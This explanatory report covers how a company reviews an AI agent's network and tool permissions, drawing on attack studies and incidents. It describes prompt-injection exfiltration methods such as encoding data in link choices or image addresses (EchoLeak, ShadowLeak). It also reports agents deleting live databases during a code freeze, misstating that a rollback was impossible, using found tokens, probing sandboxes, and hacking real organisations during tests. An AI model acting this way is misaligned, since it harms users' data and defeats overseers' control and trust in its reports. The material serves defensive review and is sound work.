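The reviewer then asks whether the destination accepts uploads or relays requests. A reputable site can still be unsafe, because the attacker may have an account there. *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), a guide from the security vendor PromptArmor, gives several examples. Anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code, so an agent could publish stolen data there. Google's document site also hosts Google Forms, and an attacker can create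 a form that accepts answers through an ordinary GET request. An agent could also send data to any service that lets programs write to it, if the attacker's instruction supplies an access key. PromptArmor has an interest in making allowlists sound difficult, but a reviewer can check these examples directly.

Once the reviewer knows which destinations are acceptable, the rules should name exact hosts and methods. A wildcard for all of Amazon's cloud addresses also admits any server that an attacker rents from Amazon. The software may also widen an entry automatically. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation, an entry for a domain includes all its subdomains. Anthropic also warns about domain names that imitate a trusted domain by using a letter from another alphabet. NVIDIA's baseline policy for the agent OpenClaw is a good model of a narrow list. It limits npm access to GET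 requests, which should prevent the agent from publishing a package, and leaves out GitHub until somebody needs it.

The reviewer must also confirm that the company logs both permitted and refused traffic. The NSA recommends recording the exact parameters of each call and the identities involved. If the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, the company should record that, or an investigator may take the absence of a suspicious address as evidence that no data left the network. The log also needs protection, because a logged address that contains stolen data is another copy of that data.

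Then the reviewer tests the refusals from inside the agent's environment. The test should try each of these:

- a page on an unlisted site
- a connection to a numeric address
- a look-up of an unlisted name
- a POST request to an approved host
- a redirect from an approved host to an unlisted one
- an internal address

All six should fail and appear in the log. A permitted request should succeed in the same test, because a broken network connection would also make all six fail. Vinay Thakker of KloudStax, interviewed in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, recommends automating the test for off-list hosts and running it whenever someone adds a tool or connector, because that is when the exposure changes.

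Finally, the reviewer sets the events that require a new review, such as a new host, a new type of data or another tool in the same session. The NSA warns that an approved MCP server can gain new capabilities without anyone reapproving it, so the company can't depend on the supplier to announce a change. The company needs software that compares the server's current tools with the approved ones.

### The review of `fetch_url`

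Suppose the support desk asks for `fetch_url` so that the agent can include a parcel's status in its draft replies. The review might find the following, with invented details:

| Step | Finding |
|---|---|
| **Destinations and who connects** | The desk needs the tracking pages of two couriers. The tool can reach any public site. It runs on the company's own server, so its traffic passes through the company's proxy. |
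| **Data that may go there** | One tracking number per request. The agent's context also holds the customer's name, address and order history. |
| **Uploads and relays** | Both couriers' sites have contact forms. One sends visitors through an outside marketing service before it shows the tracking page. |
| **Hosts and methods** | The desk asked for every site and didn't mention methods. Both couriers also offer a service for programs, on a separate host, that takes a tracking number by GET and returns a status. |
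| **Logging** | The proxy records host names but doesn't decrypt addresses. |
| **Refusal test** | Failed. The tool loaded a page from an unlisted site and got a reply from an internal address. |
| **Re-review** | The request named no end date or trigger. |

The reviewer can't approve this request as it stands. One alternative is to approve `fetch_url` with limits, and several are available.

Like Meta's travel assistant, Anthropic's fetch tool doesn't open addresses that the model has made up. It opens only those that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in the user's message or a tool's result. But a ticket reaches the agent as a tool's result, so links in the ticket appear to qualify. An attacker could include 36 links, one for each letter and digit, and have the agent open them in an order that spells out a name. Each fetch would reveal one character, or about 5.2 bits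 (log₂ 36), so if the company allowed five fetches per request, the attacker would get five characters from each request. Willison (2026) reports that links inside fetched pages allowed a similar leak, which Anthropic has since closed. An allowlist of the two couriers would block the links in the ticket, because those links lead to the attacker's site.

OpenAI's rule is stricter in one respect. Its software automatically opens an address only if that exact address is already in an independent index of the public web, which has no access to users' conversations. The index won't contain an address that the agent has just built out of a customer's details, but it shouldn't contain a customer's own tracking page either, so the rule would keep the agent from automatically opening many of the pages the desk wants. OpenAI's software can also show users the information that a request would send and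 ask them to confirm it, but then an employee would have to check the request for each parcel.

The remaining limit would allow only GET requests, and only to the two couriers' websites. This would stop the agent from sending data straight to an attacker. A misled agent could still put a customer's address into a request to a courier, but the attacker probably couldn't read it there, so the risk is modest. One courier's pages would break unless the reviewer also allowed the marketing service's host.

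A safer substitute is a narrow tool of the kind that OWASP recommends. The company can build a `track_parcel` tool that takes only an order number. Ordinary software checks that the order belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket, finds the tracking number and sends it to the courier's API. The tool returns a date and one of six fixed statuses, such as "delivered". The model never writes a web address, and no text from the courier's site enters the conversation. Silverlock uses the same idea for an agent that reconciles accounts. Before the agent sees any protected data, the software closes the agent's other outbound routes and leaves only a tool that posts a stored result, with fixed fields and no free text, to a single channel.

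The reviewer therefore refuses `fetch_url` and approves `track_parcel` with these limits:

- Only the program behind `track_parcel` may connect to the two couriers' hosts, and only by GET.
- The proxy decrypts these requests and logs each one, including refusals.
- The six refusal tests run every night, and the tool switches off if any of them fails.
- The approval ends on 31 January 2027, along with the refund tool's.
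- A new host or courier, or a status field that accepts free text, requires a new review.

If the desk gets 400 questions about parcels a week and the two couriers carry 380 of those parcels, employees still have to look up the other 20. At two minutes each, that takes 40 minutes a week, which is a small amount of work for keeping the agent off the web. If neither courier offered a service for programs, refusing web access completely would leave employees with about 13 hours of lookups a week. The reviewer could then reasonably accept `fetch_url` with an allowlist of the couriers' websites, once the faults that the test found are fixed.

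### What a strict list costs

The support desk is an easy case because it needs only two destinations. Somebody who asks an agent to research a new market can't say in advance which sites will be useful, and a short list would defeat the purpose. NVIDIA's red team concedes that no list suits every use. Thakker's answer is to base outbound access on the data the agent can read. A research agent that can't see anything internal can have fairly broad access to the web, while an agent that reads customers' emails next to their records should have no open outbound path. The right limit therefore depends on which tools are in the session, so even a supporter of network limits needs the combination test to decide how strict they should be.

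Lists also take work to maintain. If a courier moves its service to a new host, every look-up fails until someone updates the rule. Preset lists reduce this work, but they have to be broad enough for many customers. OpenAI's preset for common programming needs contains about 70 domains, including those of Google, GitHub, npm and Microsoft's cloud service Azure, several of which PromptArmor warns about. Restricting methods to GET would block an upload to npm, but not an answer to a Google Form if the entry for Google also covers its document site. For software packages, Thakker recommends an internal copy of the public library, which replaces several public hosts with one that the company controls, though the company then has to keep the copy up to date.

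These burdens create pressure for wildcard entries. Silverlock notes that the people who set access policies may grant too much to avoid support tickets, and a single wildcard can prevent many of them. The company can discourage this by keeping its network rules under version control, as NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* recommends, so that every wildcard is recorded with a name and date. Adding legitimate hosts quickly also helps, because people will ask for a wildcard if a new host takes three weeks to approve.

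Logs of refused traffic can show which entries are missing, but a reviewer shouldn't add a host just because the agent keeps requesting it. Silverlock points out that an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. A refused request is better evidence of a real need if it coincides with failed work and the data's owner supports the change.

A fixed list of allowed destinations has to cover everything the agent needs during its task, so at most moments it allows more than the agent needs. Silverlock proposes a "Trust Ratchet" that removes destinations as the task goes on. When the accounts agent collects a payment report, the harness holds the report back while the network closes the connection to the payment company. The harness releases the report to the model only after every checkpoint has confirmed the change, and nothing can restore the connection during that task.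 Silverlock acknowledges that a broad ratchet will also block harmless work.

The support desk would soon run into that problem. The agent often has to read a customer's account to find out which parcel the customer means, and a simple ratchet would then close the couriers' hosts. The policy could keep `track_parcel` open after that, because the tool's fixed fields have almost no room for a customer's data, but it couldn't safely keep `fetch_url` open.

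## How much safer is an agent that can only read?

The company could avoid most of these reviews by refusing all write and external-network tools. The support agent would keep `read_ticket` and `read_account`, and no planted instruction could make it pay anyone, but employees would spend about ten hours a week copying refunds from its drafts. Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how much danger would remain. One lets an agent look up its user's own data without a check, on the grounds that a look-up does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. The other counts some look-ups as security failures in themselves.

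### Letting look-ups through unchecked

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tests a program that uses ordinary code to check every tool call against a plan of the user's task. A language model writes the plan from the user's request and the full list of tools. The plan lists which tools the task needs, which arguments the request already fixes and which steps have to come first. As with CaMeL, planted text can't add a step, because the model writes the plan before the agent reads any data.

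In one AgentDojo task, the user asks who is invited to a networking event and wants their email addresses. The plan contains only calendar and contact look-ups. The event's description contains a planted instruction to email an attacker, and the unprotected agent followed it. With the audit in place, the code would have blocked the email because the plan includes no tool for sending one.

The drawback is that the plans leave things out. At least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had omitted, and the audit raised false alarms on many more. When Shavit examined 73 harmless calls that the full audit had flagged, 32 of them only looked up the user's own data. To get rid of these alarms, Shavit read the descriptions of AgentDojo's 69 tools and sorted them by hand before running the experiment:

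- **44 local reads** return the user's own mail, calendar, files, chats, travel details or bank data, and have no effect outside.
- **1 external read**, `get_webpage`, can carry data out in the address it requests.
- **24 writes or outward actions** change something or send something.

Local reads then run without a check, while the audit still covers the other 25 tools.

Shavit tested this on AgentDojo's published logs of an agent running a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The agent carried out the attacker's goal in 300 of 629 attacked runs. The table covers the 76 tasks that Shavit held back for testing. With no defence, 45.7% of attacks on those tasks succeeded. Each cell gives the result when the audit checks local reads, followed by the result when it exempts them.

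| What the audit checks | Harmless tasks with a false alarm | Attacks missed at the first malicious call | Attacks missed at the first harmful call |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tools** | 16.2% → 8.8% | 10.2% → 17.8% | 9.6% → 9.6% |
| **Tools and arguments** | 32.9% → 25.4% | 5.5% → 13.4% | 4.3% → 4.3% |
| **Everything, including the order of steps** | 40.4% → 31.6% | 3.3% → 11.4% | 2.0% → 2.0% |

The last two columns differ because many attacks start with a look-up. To steal a password from the user's inbox, an attacker first has the agent search the inbox and then has it send the result. The exemption for local reads lets the search through, so the audit misses more attacks at the first malicious call, but it still checks the email that would carry the password out. Shavit therefore prefers the version that checks tools and arguments and exempts local reads. That version blocks 8.8% of harmless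 tasks outright, compared with 31.1% for the full audit without the exemption.

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Shavit defines a harmful call as a malicious call that is not a local read. A defence that ignores local reads can therefore hardly do worse on this measure. The full audit could still have produced a worse result, because an exempt look-up counts as a completed step and can unlock a later one, but it did not. Shavit discloses adding the measure after seeing that the exemption changed which call came first, and reports both measures.

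When Shavit also exempted `get_webpage` from the full audit, the share of attacks missed at the harmful step rose from 2.0% to 5.8%, while false alarms fell from 31.6% of harmless tasks to 26.8%. Exempting this one external read nearly tripled the share of missed attacks, which is good evidence for treating external reads as a separate class.

Shavit found a write or a web request in all but two of the successful attacks in the test set, so an agent with only the 44 local reads would have resisted almost all of them. But AgentDojo defines the attackers' goals, and most are actions such as sending an email or moving money. A company therefore can't use this result to estimate how often a real attacker would be satisfied with a look-up.

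The result also comes from an old agent. When Shavit tried 20 attacks on a live agent running the newer GPT-5.2, the agent read the planted text every time but never followed it, so the audit had nothing to prevent. A much simpler defence did nearly as well on the old logs. AgentDojo includes a filter that has a model pick the relevant tools before the agent starts. The filter cut the share of attacks that succeeded to 6.5% without reducing the amount of work completed, and Shavit does not claim to beat it.

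In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) also rate read-only tools as low risk and require no authorisation for them. Their system hides dangerous tools from an agent until the task needs them and someone has authorised their use. They acknowledge that it won't stop planted text from making the agent misuse a low-risk tool, and that their ratings don't account for combinations of tools.

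### A look-up that counts as a failure

*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that help run computer networks. An operator asks the agent to investigate a problem such as lost traffic, and supplies a ticket, log or chat message that may contain planted text. The agent then makes a single call to one of six simulated tools. Three are low-risk reads of performance figures, logs and written procedures. A fourth, `query_topology`, is a sensitive read that shows how the internal network is connected. The other two are a low-risk write that opens an incident ticket and a high-impact write that applies a configuration change.

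The benchmark has 130 scenarios. Forty contain no attack, 40 contain a crude one ("ignore policy"), and 40 contain a more plausible one, such as a fake note that a manager has approved a configuration change. In the other ten, the change really is approved. Shayoni and colleagues ran all 130 on three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), which gives 240 runs with an attack.

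Each scenario lists the final actions that count as unsafe. The unsafe action is usually a configuration change without verified approval, but in a few scenarios it is a call to `query_topology`, because the structure of a company's network may be sensitive. The test stops after one call, so the look-up counts as a failure even though the agent never sends the information anywhere.

With no defence, 198 of the 240 runs ended in an unsafe action, or 82.5%. The table shows how the rate depended on what the planted text was trying to achieve:

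| Attack goal | No defence | Warning in the prompt | Configuration changes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe configuration change | 80.0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Configuration change made too early | 83.3% | 24.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe routing change | 77.8% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Unsafe change to access rules | 83.3% | 23.3% | 0% |
| Unauthorised service change | 85.7% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Unsafe dismissal of a security alert | 79.2% | 25.0% | 0% |
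| Bypass of change control | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| **Exposure of sensitive information** | **100%** | **91.7%** | **100%** |

Of the 198 failures, 186 were high-impact writes and 12 were sensitive reads. A block on configuration changes prevented all the writes but none of the reads. The warning reduced the writes from 186 to 50 but stopped only one read. It told the models that high-impact tools need verified approval, and they may not have considered a look-up high-impact.

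The totals differ by a factor of about 15 because Shayoni and colleagues wrote far more scenarios about configuration changes, so the gap doesn't show that write access is 15 times as dangerous as read access. The 12 read failures come from four scenarios, each run on three models, and the attack worked every time. In the other 76 attack scenarios, it worked in 186 of 228 runs, or 82%. Four scenarios are too few to show that reads are easier to misuse, but nothing in the data suggests that they are harder.

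The agents also took an unsafe action in 2 of the 120 runs without an attack. The block on configuration changes did not stop either action, so both were presumably unnecessary look-ups of the network's structure.

The drawback of a total block is that it also refused the configuration change in all 30 runs where the change was approved. Shayoni and colleagues' own defence checks a trusted approval record before allowing a change. It allowed all 30 approved changes and no unsafe action in the 240 attacks. They say it also enforces constraints on sensitive reads, but they give its rules only for configuration changes, so a company would have to decide for itself when a look-up should need approval.

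### Two definitions of harm

Most of the disagreement between the papers comes from their different definitions. Under Shavit's definition, `query_topology` is a local read, so the 12 look-ups would not count and blocking configuration changes would score a perfect zero. Under Shayoni and colleagues' definition, searching private email at an attacker's request could be a failure even if the agent sent nothing. The closest measure to that is Shavit's result at the first malicious call, where the exemption raises the share of attacks that the full audit misses from 3.3% to 11.4%. The comparison is rough because that measure counts every malicious look-up, including those that return nothing sensitive.

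The studies also use different models and tasks, and NetInjectBench stops after a single step. Those differences affect how often an attack works, but the papers' real disagreement is over whether a look-up should count as harm, which no experiment can settle for every company.

How much safer a read-only agent is depends on who sees what it reads. If a network agent reports only to an engineer who could open the same network map, an unnecessary look-up does almost no harm. If the software automatically posts every answer in a chat channel that outside contractors can read, the look-up could easily leak information to them, and there may be no separate tool call at which a program could stop it. A similar problem arises inside the company when the agent's login has wider access than the person using it. For example, an employee who is allowed to see only her own department's salaries could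 receive everyone's.

Shavit's exemption is therefore reasonable for an agent that reads only what its user may see and reports only to that user. If either condition fails, sensitive look-ups need their own check. The support agent's `read_account` meets the second condition, but its login gives access to more data than any one ticket requires.

### How a displayed answer can send data out

The program that displays an agent's answers can leak data even if the agent reports only to its user, as with the link previews in the support example. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mail and files. Copilot could not send email on its own. Its searches would have been local reads under Shavit's classification, and the audit would have allowed them all.

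The attack began with an ordinary-looking email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about something at work, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email along with genuine documents. Text in the email caused Copilot to add an image to its answer, with private data from those documents in the image's web address. The employee's program loaded the image to display the answer, and the request carried the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft had a filter for planted instructions, another for outside links and a list of sites that images could load from, but the researchers found a way around each of them.

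Researchers at Aim Security discovered the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public announcement in June, and knew of no customers who had been attacked this way. The flaw received high severity scores even though the product had no obvious way to send anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

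EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, so "theft" is too strong a word in Reddy and Gujral's description of it as the first known case in which prompt injection led to real data theft from a product in use. The basic method was also not new. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, found in February 2024, in which Copilot put data from the user's inbox into a link. The user had to click the link for that attack to work, while EchoLeak needed no click.

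A list of an agent's tools may leave out one of its routes to the outside. A company that wants a read-only agent should also review the software that displays the agent's output, treating it as an external-network tool. The support desk could have its ticket software show drafts as plain text, with no images or link previews. A tester can check this by having the agent write a draft that includes the address of an image on the company's own test server. If the server receives a request when an employee opens the draft, the agent can send data out, even if its tools are all labelled read-only.

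### Accidents with write access

Removing an agent's write access should reduce accidents more reliably than attacks, because attackers can adapt by going after the data the agent can still read. Several recent cases show what removing it would have prevented and what the drawbacks would have been.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code freeze", when nothing in the live system was supposed to change. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, with nothing in the software to enforce it.

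The agent told Lemkin that the deletion could not be rolled back (undone by restoring an earlier version), but in a post reproduced by LatestLY he wrote that the rollback did work. He might have recovered sooner if he had checked the backups instead of asking the agent. The agent also said that it had panicked, but that explanation is no more reliable than its claim about the rollback.

Read-only access to the live database would have prevented this accident with little disruption, because the agent could have done its development work on a separate copy. After the incident, Replit began separating the development and live databases automatically. According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive also pointed out that users could restore the product's backups with one click.

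A case from April 2026 is better documented, because both PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, and its hosting company published accounts. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the PocketOS founder's account of how Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and caused a 30-hour outage. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credentials problem, according to a report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026).

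Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes what happened next from the point of view of Railway, the hosting company. The agent found an access token stored on the user's machine and used it to tell Railway to delete a storage volume. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to a single project. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same command directly, Railway deleted the volume immediately. The command also hid the backups from the customer, so they seemed to be gone too.

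Railway recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. It extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent by programs. The customer could not have reversed the deletion without help, and nobody could undo the outage.

For an agent that can run commands, read-only access has to cover every credential it can reach. In this incident, the agent had no tool for deleting volumes, but it could run commands, and it found a Railway token that someone had left on the machine and that allowed deletion. A reviewer could have marked every official tool except the command line as read-only and still missed this danger. A read-only token would have prevented the deletion, as would having no Railway token on the machine.

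The damage can also affect someone who never agreed to the risk. In an August 2026 notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) relayed an ABC News report that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not approved this, and the assistant couldn't reverse it. ASD doesn't say whether the gym's staff put the customer back.

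Read-only access would have protected the other customer, but the user would have had to book the class in person. A better limit would let the assistant create and cancel only its own user's bookings. The user can't impose that limit, because only the gym's software can check whose place on the list a request would change. ASD therefore also advises developers of online services to test their software for weaknesses and authenticate users properly.

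None of these cases clearly involved permanent data loss. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* describes another case that reportedly did. A developer asked Claude Code to rebuild a copy of a project, and the agent wrote a clean-up script that removed 48,218 files in 103 seconds, including the version history that could have restored them. The developer admitted to having no proper backup elsewhere. Read-only access would have protected the files but also prevented the agent from making the copy. The agent needed write access to the copy and read-only access to the original. The only source for this account is a Reddit post that the developer has since deleted, so it is much harder to verify than the other cases and is a useful illustration but poor evidence.

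### No rate of harm per permission

Incident reports don't show how often granting write access leads to damage, because they don't give the total number of agents with that access. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. If those cases came from 10,000 agents with write access, nearly 2% of them caused damage. If they came from ten million, the figure is about 0.002%, and a company should grant the permission much more freely.

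A company also cannot compare reading with writing by counting incidents, because people notice within minutes when a live database disappears, while a leak may leave no sign. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives the example of ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that researchers reported in June 2025. A planted email could make the feature send inbox data to an attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own monitoring might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August. There is no evidence of actual victims, but if there had been a few, incident records would probably not include them.

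The reports that do exist can be wrong about severity. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss", although Railway recovered everything. Anyone using that monitor to count incidents by severity would misclassify PocketOS.

A company can calculate an error rate for its own agents because its logs record how often they used each permission. The support agent would issue about 2,600 small refunds in the 90 days before its approval expires. If none of them is wrong, and mistakes happen independently, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.12%, since the chance of seeing no errors at that rate is (1 − 0.0012)²⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. At that rate, the desk would pay roughly 12 wrong refunds a year, worth at most £240. The company could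 tolerate that loss, but not the same error rate in a tool that can delete its customer database, so three months without an accident would justify renewing the refund permission but not granting the deletion tool. The calculation leaves out attackers, who may not try anything until the agent has access to something worth stealing.

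## Do approved limits stay in force?

According to its record, the refund tool's login can only read orders and issue refunds. Daniel Reid checked this before he approved the tool in early November, and Helen Marsh will probably rely on it when she asks for a renewal in January. By then, a developer may have given the login more permissions, or the supplier of a connected server may have added a function. A firewall rule on the approved list may never have taken effect. Three months without an accident is a good reason to renew the permission only if the agent was under the recorded limits the whole time.

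### Test environments that were open to the internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking skills. Each test, in an environment built by an outside company, Irregular, asked the model to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular also believed there was no access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

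In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The other two cases involved one run each. Anthropic found these six runs in a review of 141,006 runs. When it published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

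Anthropic had selected those runs because it believed the models could have reached the internet in them. In September, it reported a fourth intrusion, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Models had therefore been reaching the internet from supposedly sealed environments for about six months before anyone noticed, and the investigators were initially wrong about which environments were open.

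In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blames human error and time pressure. He says the isolation controls were not set up as intended for the specific tests, and that the fix was straightforward and took less than a day. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw, so one supplier's mistakes can undermine limits that several customers think they have.

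### What a test of the connection would have shown

The refusal tests in an egress review include trying to load a page from an unlisted site. In Irregular's misconfigured environments, the page would have loaded, and the engineer would have known within seconds that the description was wrong. Anthropic similarly concludes that carefully validating every internet path beforehand would have helped to surface the problem sooner. This is hindsight, but the fault was an open connection, about the easiest kind to find.

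The test has to run in every environment, because Lahav's explanation suggests that only some had the fault. If a supplier maintains 200 environments and three are open, an engineer who checks ten at random has only a 14% chance of including an open one. A script can check all 200. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks partners that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also acknowledges that Anthropic had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself.

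The false description may also have made the models more dangerous, because a model that believes it has no internet access can mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise. Anthropic largely explained the intrusions this way in July, but withdrew part of that explanation in its September assessment. When it reran Claude Mythos 5 from several points in its transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour did not meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A more accurate prompt might therefore not have prevented Mythos 5's intrusion, but Anthropic believes that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented all four.

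That strongly supports a network boundary, provided somebody tests it. Prompts are still worth correcting. Anthropic now recommends an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model it has no access. If a configuration error leaves access open, the instruction still makes sense, whereas the false claim gives the model a reason to misread what it finds.

### A permitted service with more reach than expected

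OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a different failure. In July 2026, agents under test reached the internet through a service that their environment allowed, then compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A test of forbidden connections might well have passed in that environment, because it checks only connections that should be blocked. Each service that has to stay open needs its own review, even if it runs inside the company's network. The reviewer should find out what the service can connect to, what else it will do for a caller, which login it uses and who installs its security updates. Removing services that the task doesn't need before starting these reviews saves work.

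According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Anthropic's documentation for its managed agents explains that permission to connect to a public service covers the whole destination, not just the operation the company has in mind. It therefore advises companies to review these permissions regularly.

The support desk's reviewer approved connections to two couriers so that `track_parcel` could look up a parcel's status. If a courier's service also lets callers redirect parcels, and the company's key covers both functions, the approved connection may let the agent do something nobody reviewed. The rule that allows only GET requests would probably block a redirection, but that depends on how the courier built its service. The reviewer should ask for a key that can only read parcel statuses, which would be safer. The reviewer should also check the company's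 own logging server in the same way, since the agent's environment has to reach it and it may have much wider network access than the agent.

### How far the laboratory incidents apply to a business

Few businesses run agents under the conditions of these tests. Anthropic's models were told to attack a target, ran without the usual cyber safeguards and kept working for 10 to 34 hours per run. Ziv Karliner, who runs Pillar Security, writes in SC Media that OpenAI's test was not representative of a typical enterprise deployment either. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler concluded that the first two disclosures did not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk was no longer hypothetical. The later disclosures by Google and Meta add less evidence of a pattern than independent cases would, because the same supplier oversaw the tests.

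Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also reports that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three intrusions it disclosed in July. Anthropic is assessing its own product here, and METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed to investigate the incidents.

A later Anthropic experiment, called Siren, is closer to business use because it involved routine maintenance tasks. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes how researchers built 26 sandboxes with common tools and left a misconfiguration or an easily found flaw in each. They put something useful outside, such as a login or a file, and gave the task to six models without the safeguards of the released products. In more than 1,700 scenarios, the results were:

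| | Looked outside, or tried to | Misused what they found |
|---|---|---|
| **Four most recent models** | 21–32% of scenarios | 0.6–1.6% |
| **Claude Mythos 5.1** | Not given | 12.7% |
| **Claude Mythos 5** | Not given | 25.8% |

When the researchers added six rules and a description of the sandbox to the prompt, the models left the sandbox 68% to 96% less often, so clear instructions are worth including.

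As Exame points out, these rates don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in everyday work. In 43% to 67% of scenarios, the recent models also mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and they may be less careful when they don't suspect one. Still, the results suggest that when access is left open, current models usually don't use what it exposes, but they look at it often enough that a company should want to know about the open access.

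Some evidence also comes from tasks that weren't hacking tests. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions during tests and internal use. In response, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. A support agent is much more likely to misuse a website in ways like these than to hack a stranger's database.

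The configuration error itself carries over most directly, because a company using any model can wrongly believe that its firewall blocks all traffic except to two couriers. The consequences would depend on what the agent then did. For the support desk, they would likely involve planted instructions and accidental disclosures, which the allowlist was supposed to contain.

### Permissions that grow after approval

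Limits that worked when approved can also weaken later. When a supplier adds a tool to an MCP server or rewrites a description, the agent can receive the change even if no one at the company installs anything. The NSA finds that a trusted server can often change its capabilities or its access to data without new approval, even where users had to consent to the original connection. Users often don't learn of the change. A server may gain new capabilities through a series of small improvements, none of which seems important enough to review.

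Such a change can be innocent. In an NSA example, a developer deploys a server without restrictions to provide weather information for a location, and somebody later uses it to process data about the people or equipment there. But an attacker can also exploit the lack of a second review. In a demonstration involving WhatsApp, researchers built a server that presented a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a malicious one after its second use. A reviewer who tested that server once would have seen nothing wrong, and re-review rules like Maryland's and Microsoft's would have helped only if someone had noticed the switch.

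An agent's access can also grow even if no server changes. Larry Kovalsky of the security vendor Netskope describes several ways this happens. An agent takes on the access of a system it connects to, or a developer adds a connection to solve an immediate problem. People also grant broad access because it is quicker to set up, then leave it in place once the agent works. Each decision may look reasonable, but nobody reviews the combined access.

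The Salesloft Drift theft shows the harm that broad standing access can allow. Standing access stays available whether or not a task currently needs it. Drift is Salesloft's AI sales chat agent, and its customers had connected it to their Salesforce systems, which hold customer records. In August 2025, attackers stole Drift's OAuth tokens. According to Kovalsky, the tokens carried broad access that people rarely revisited, and the attackers used them to take data from more than 700 organisations. They then searched the data for more credentials.

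The attackers used the tokens directly, so a model that resisted every planted instruction would not have stopped this attack. A rule requiring OAuth, like Maryland's, would not have stopped it either, unless someone had also limited what the tokens could reach or made them expire soon. The NSA notes that MCP's core specification does not require tokens to expire or be replaced regularly.

Kovalsky presents the theft as an example of permissions growing past what anyone approved, but his account leaves open the possibility that the customers approved too much at the start. His account is therefore good evidence for giving tokens narrow permissions, but weaker evidence for reviewing those permissions repeatedly.

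He also claims that few US government agencies could produce an up-to-date list of what their agents can reach. He cites a May 2026 survey of 275 federal IT and security leaders, in which 24% reported high or complete visibility into how AI systems interact through APIs, the interfaces programs use to communicate. The claim may well be right, but the survey isn't strong evidence for it, because visibility isn't the same as having a list and the survey's sponsor, Netskope, sells security products.

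### Ways to keep the limits in force

A company has several ways to find or prevent these differences, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Measure | What it should catch | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Pinned versions** | New or altered tools | The WhatsApp demonstration shows the danger, but not how well pinning works in practice |
| **Re-review on change** | Added capabilities, destinations or data | The NSA explains why the gap matters but gives no results for closing it |
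| **Expiring grants** | Forgotten permissions and old tokens | The Drift theft shows the cost of standing access, but not how much an expiry date would have saved |
| **Scans for unapproved servers** | Servers that staff started without a review | The NSA recommends scans but reports no effect on incidents |
| **Repeated tests of refused traffic** | Connections that should be closed | Anthropic's incidents involved open connections that a simple test would have revealed |

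The last measure has the most direct support, although it comes from a few incidents and not from a controlled comparison.

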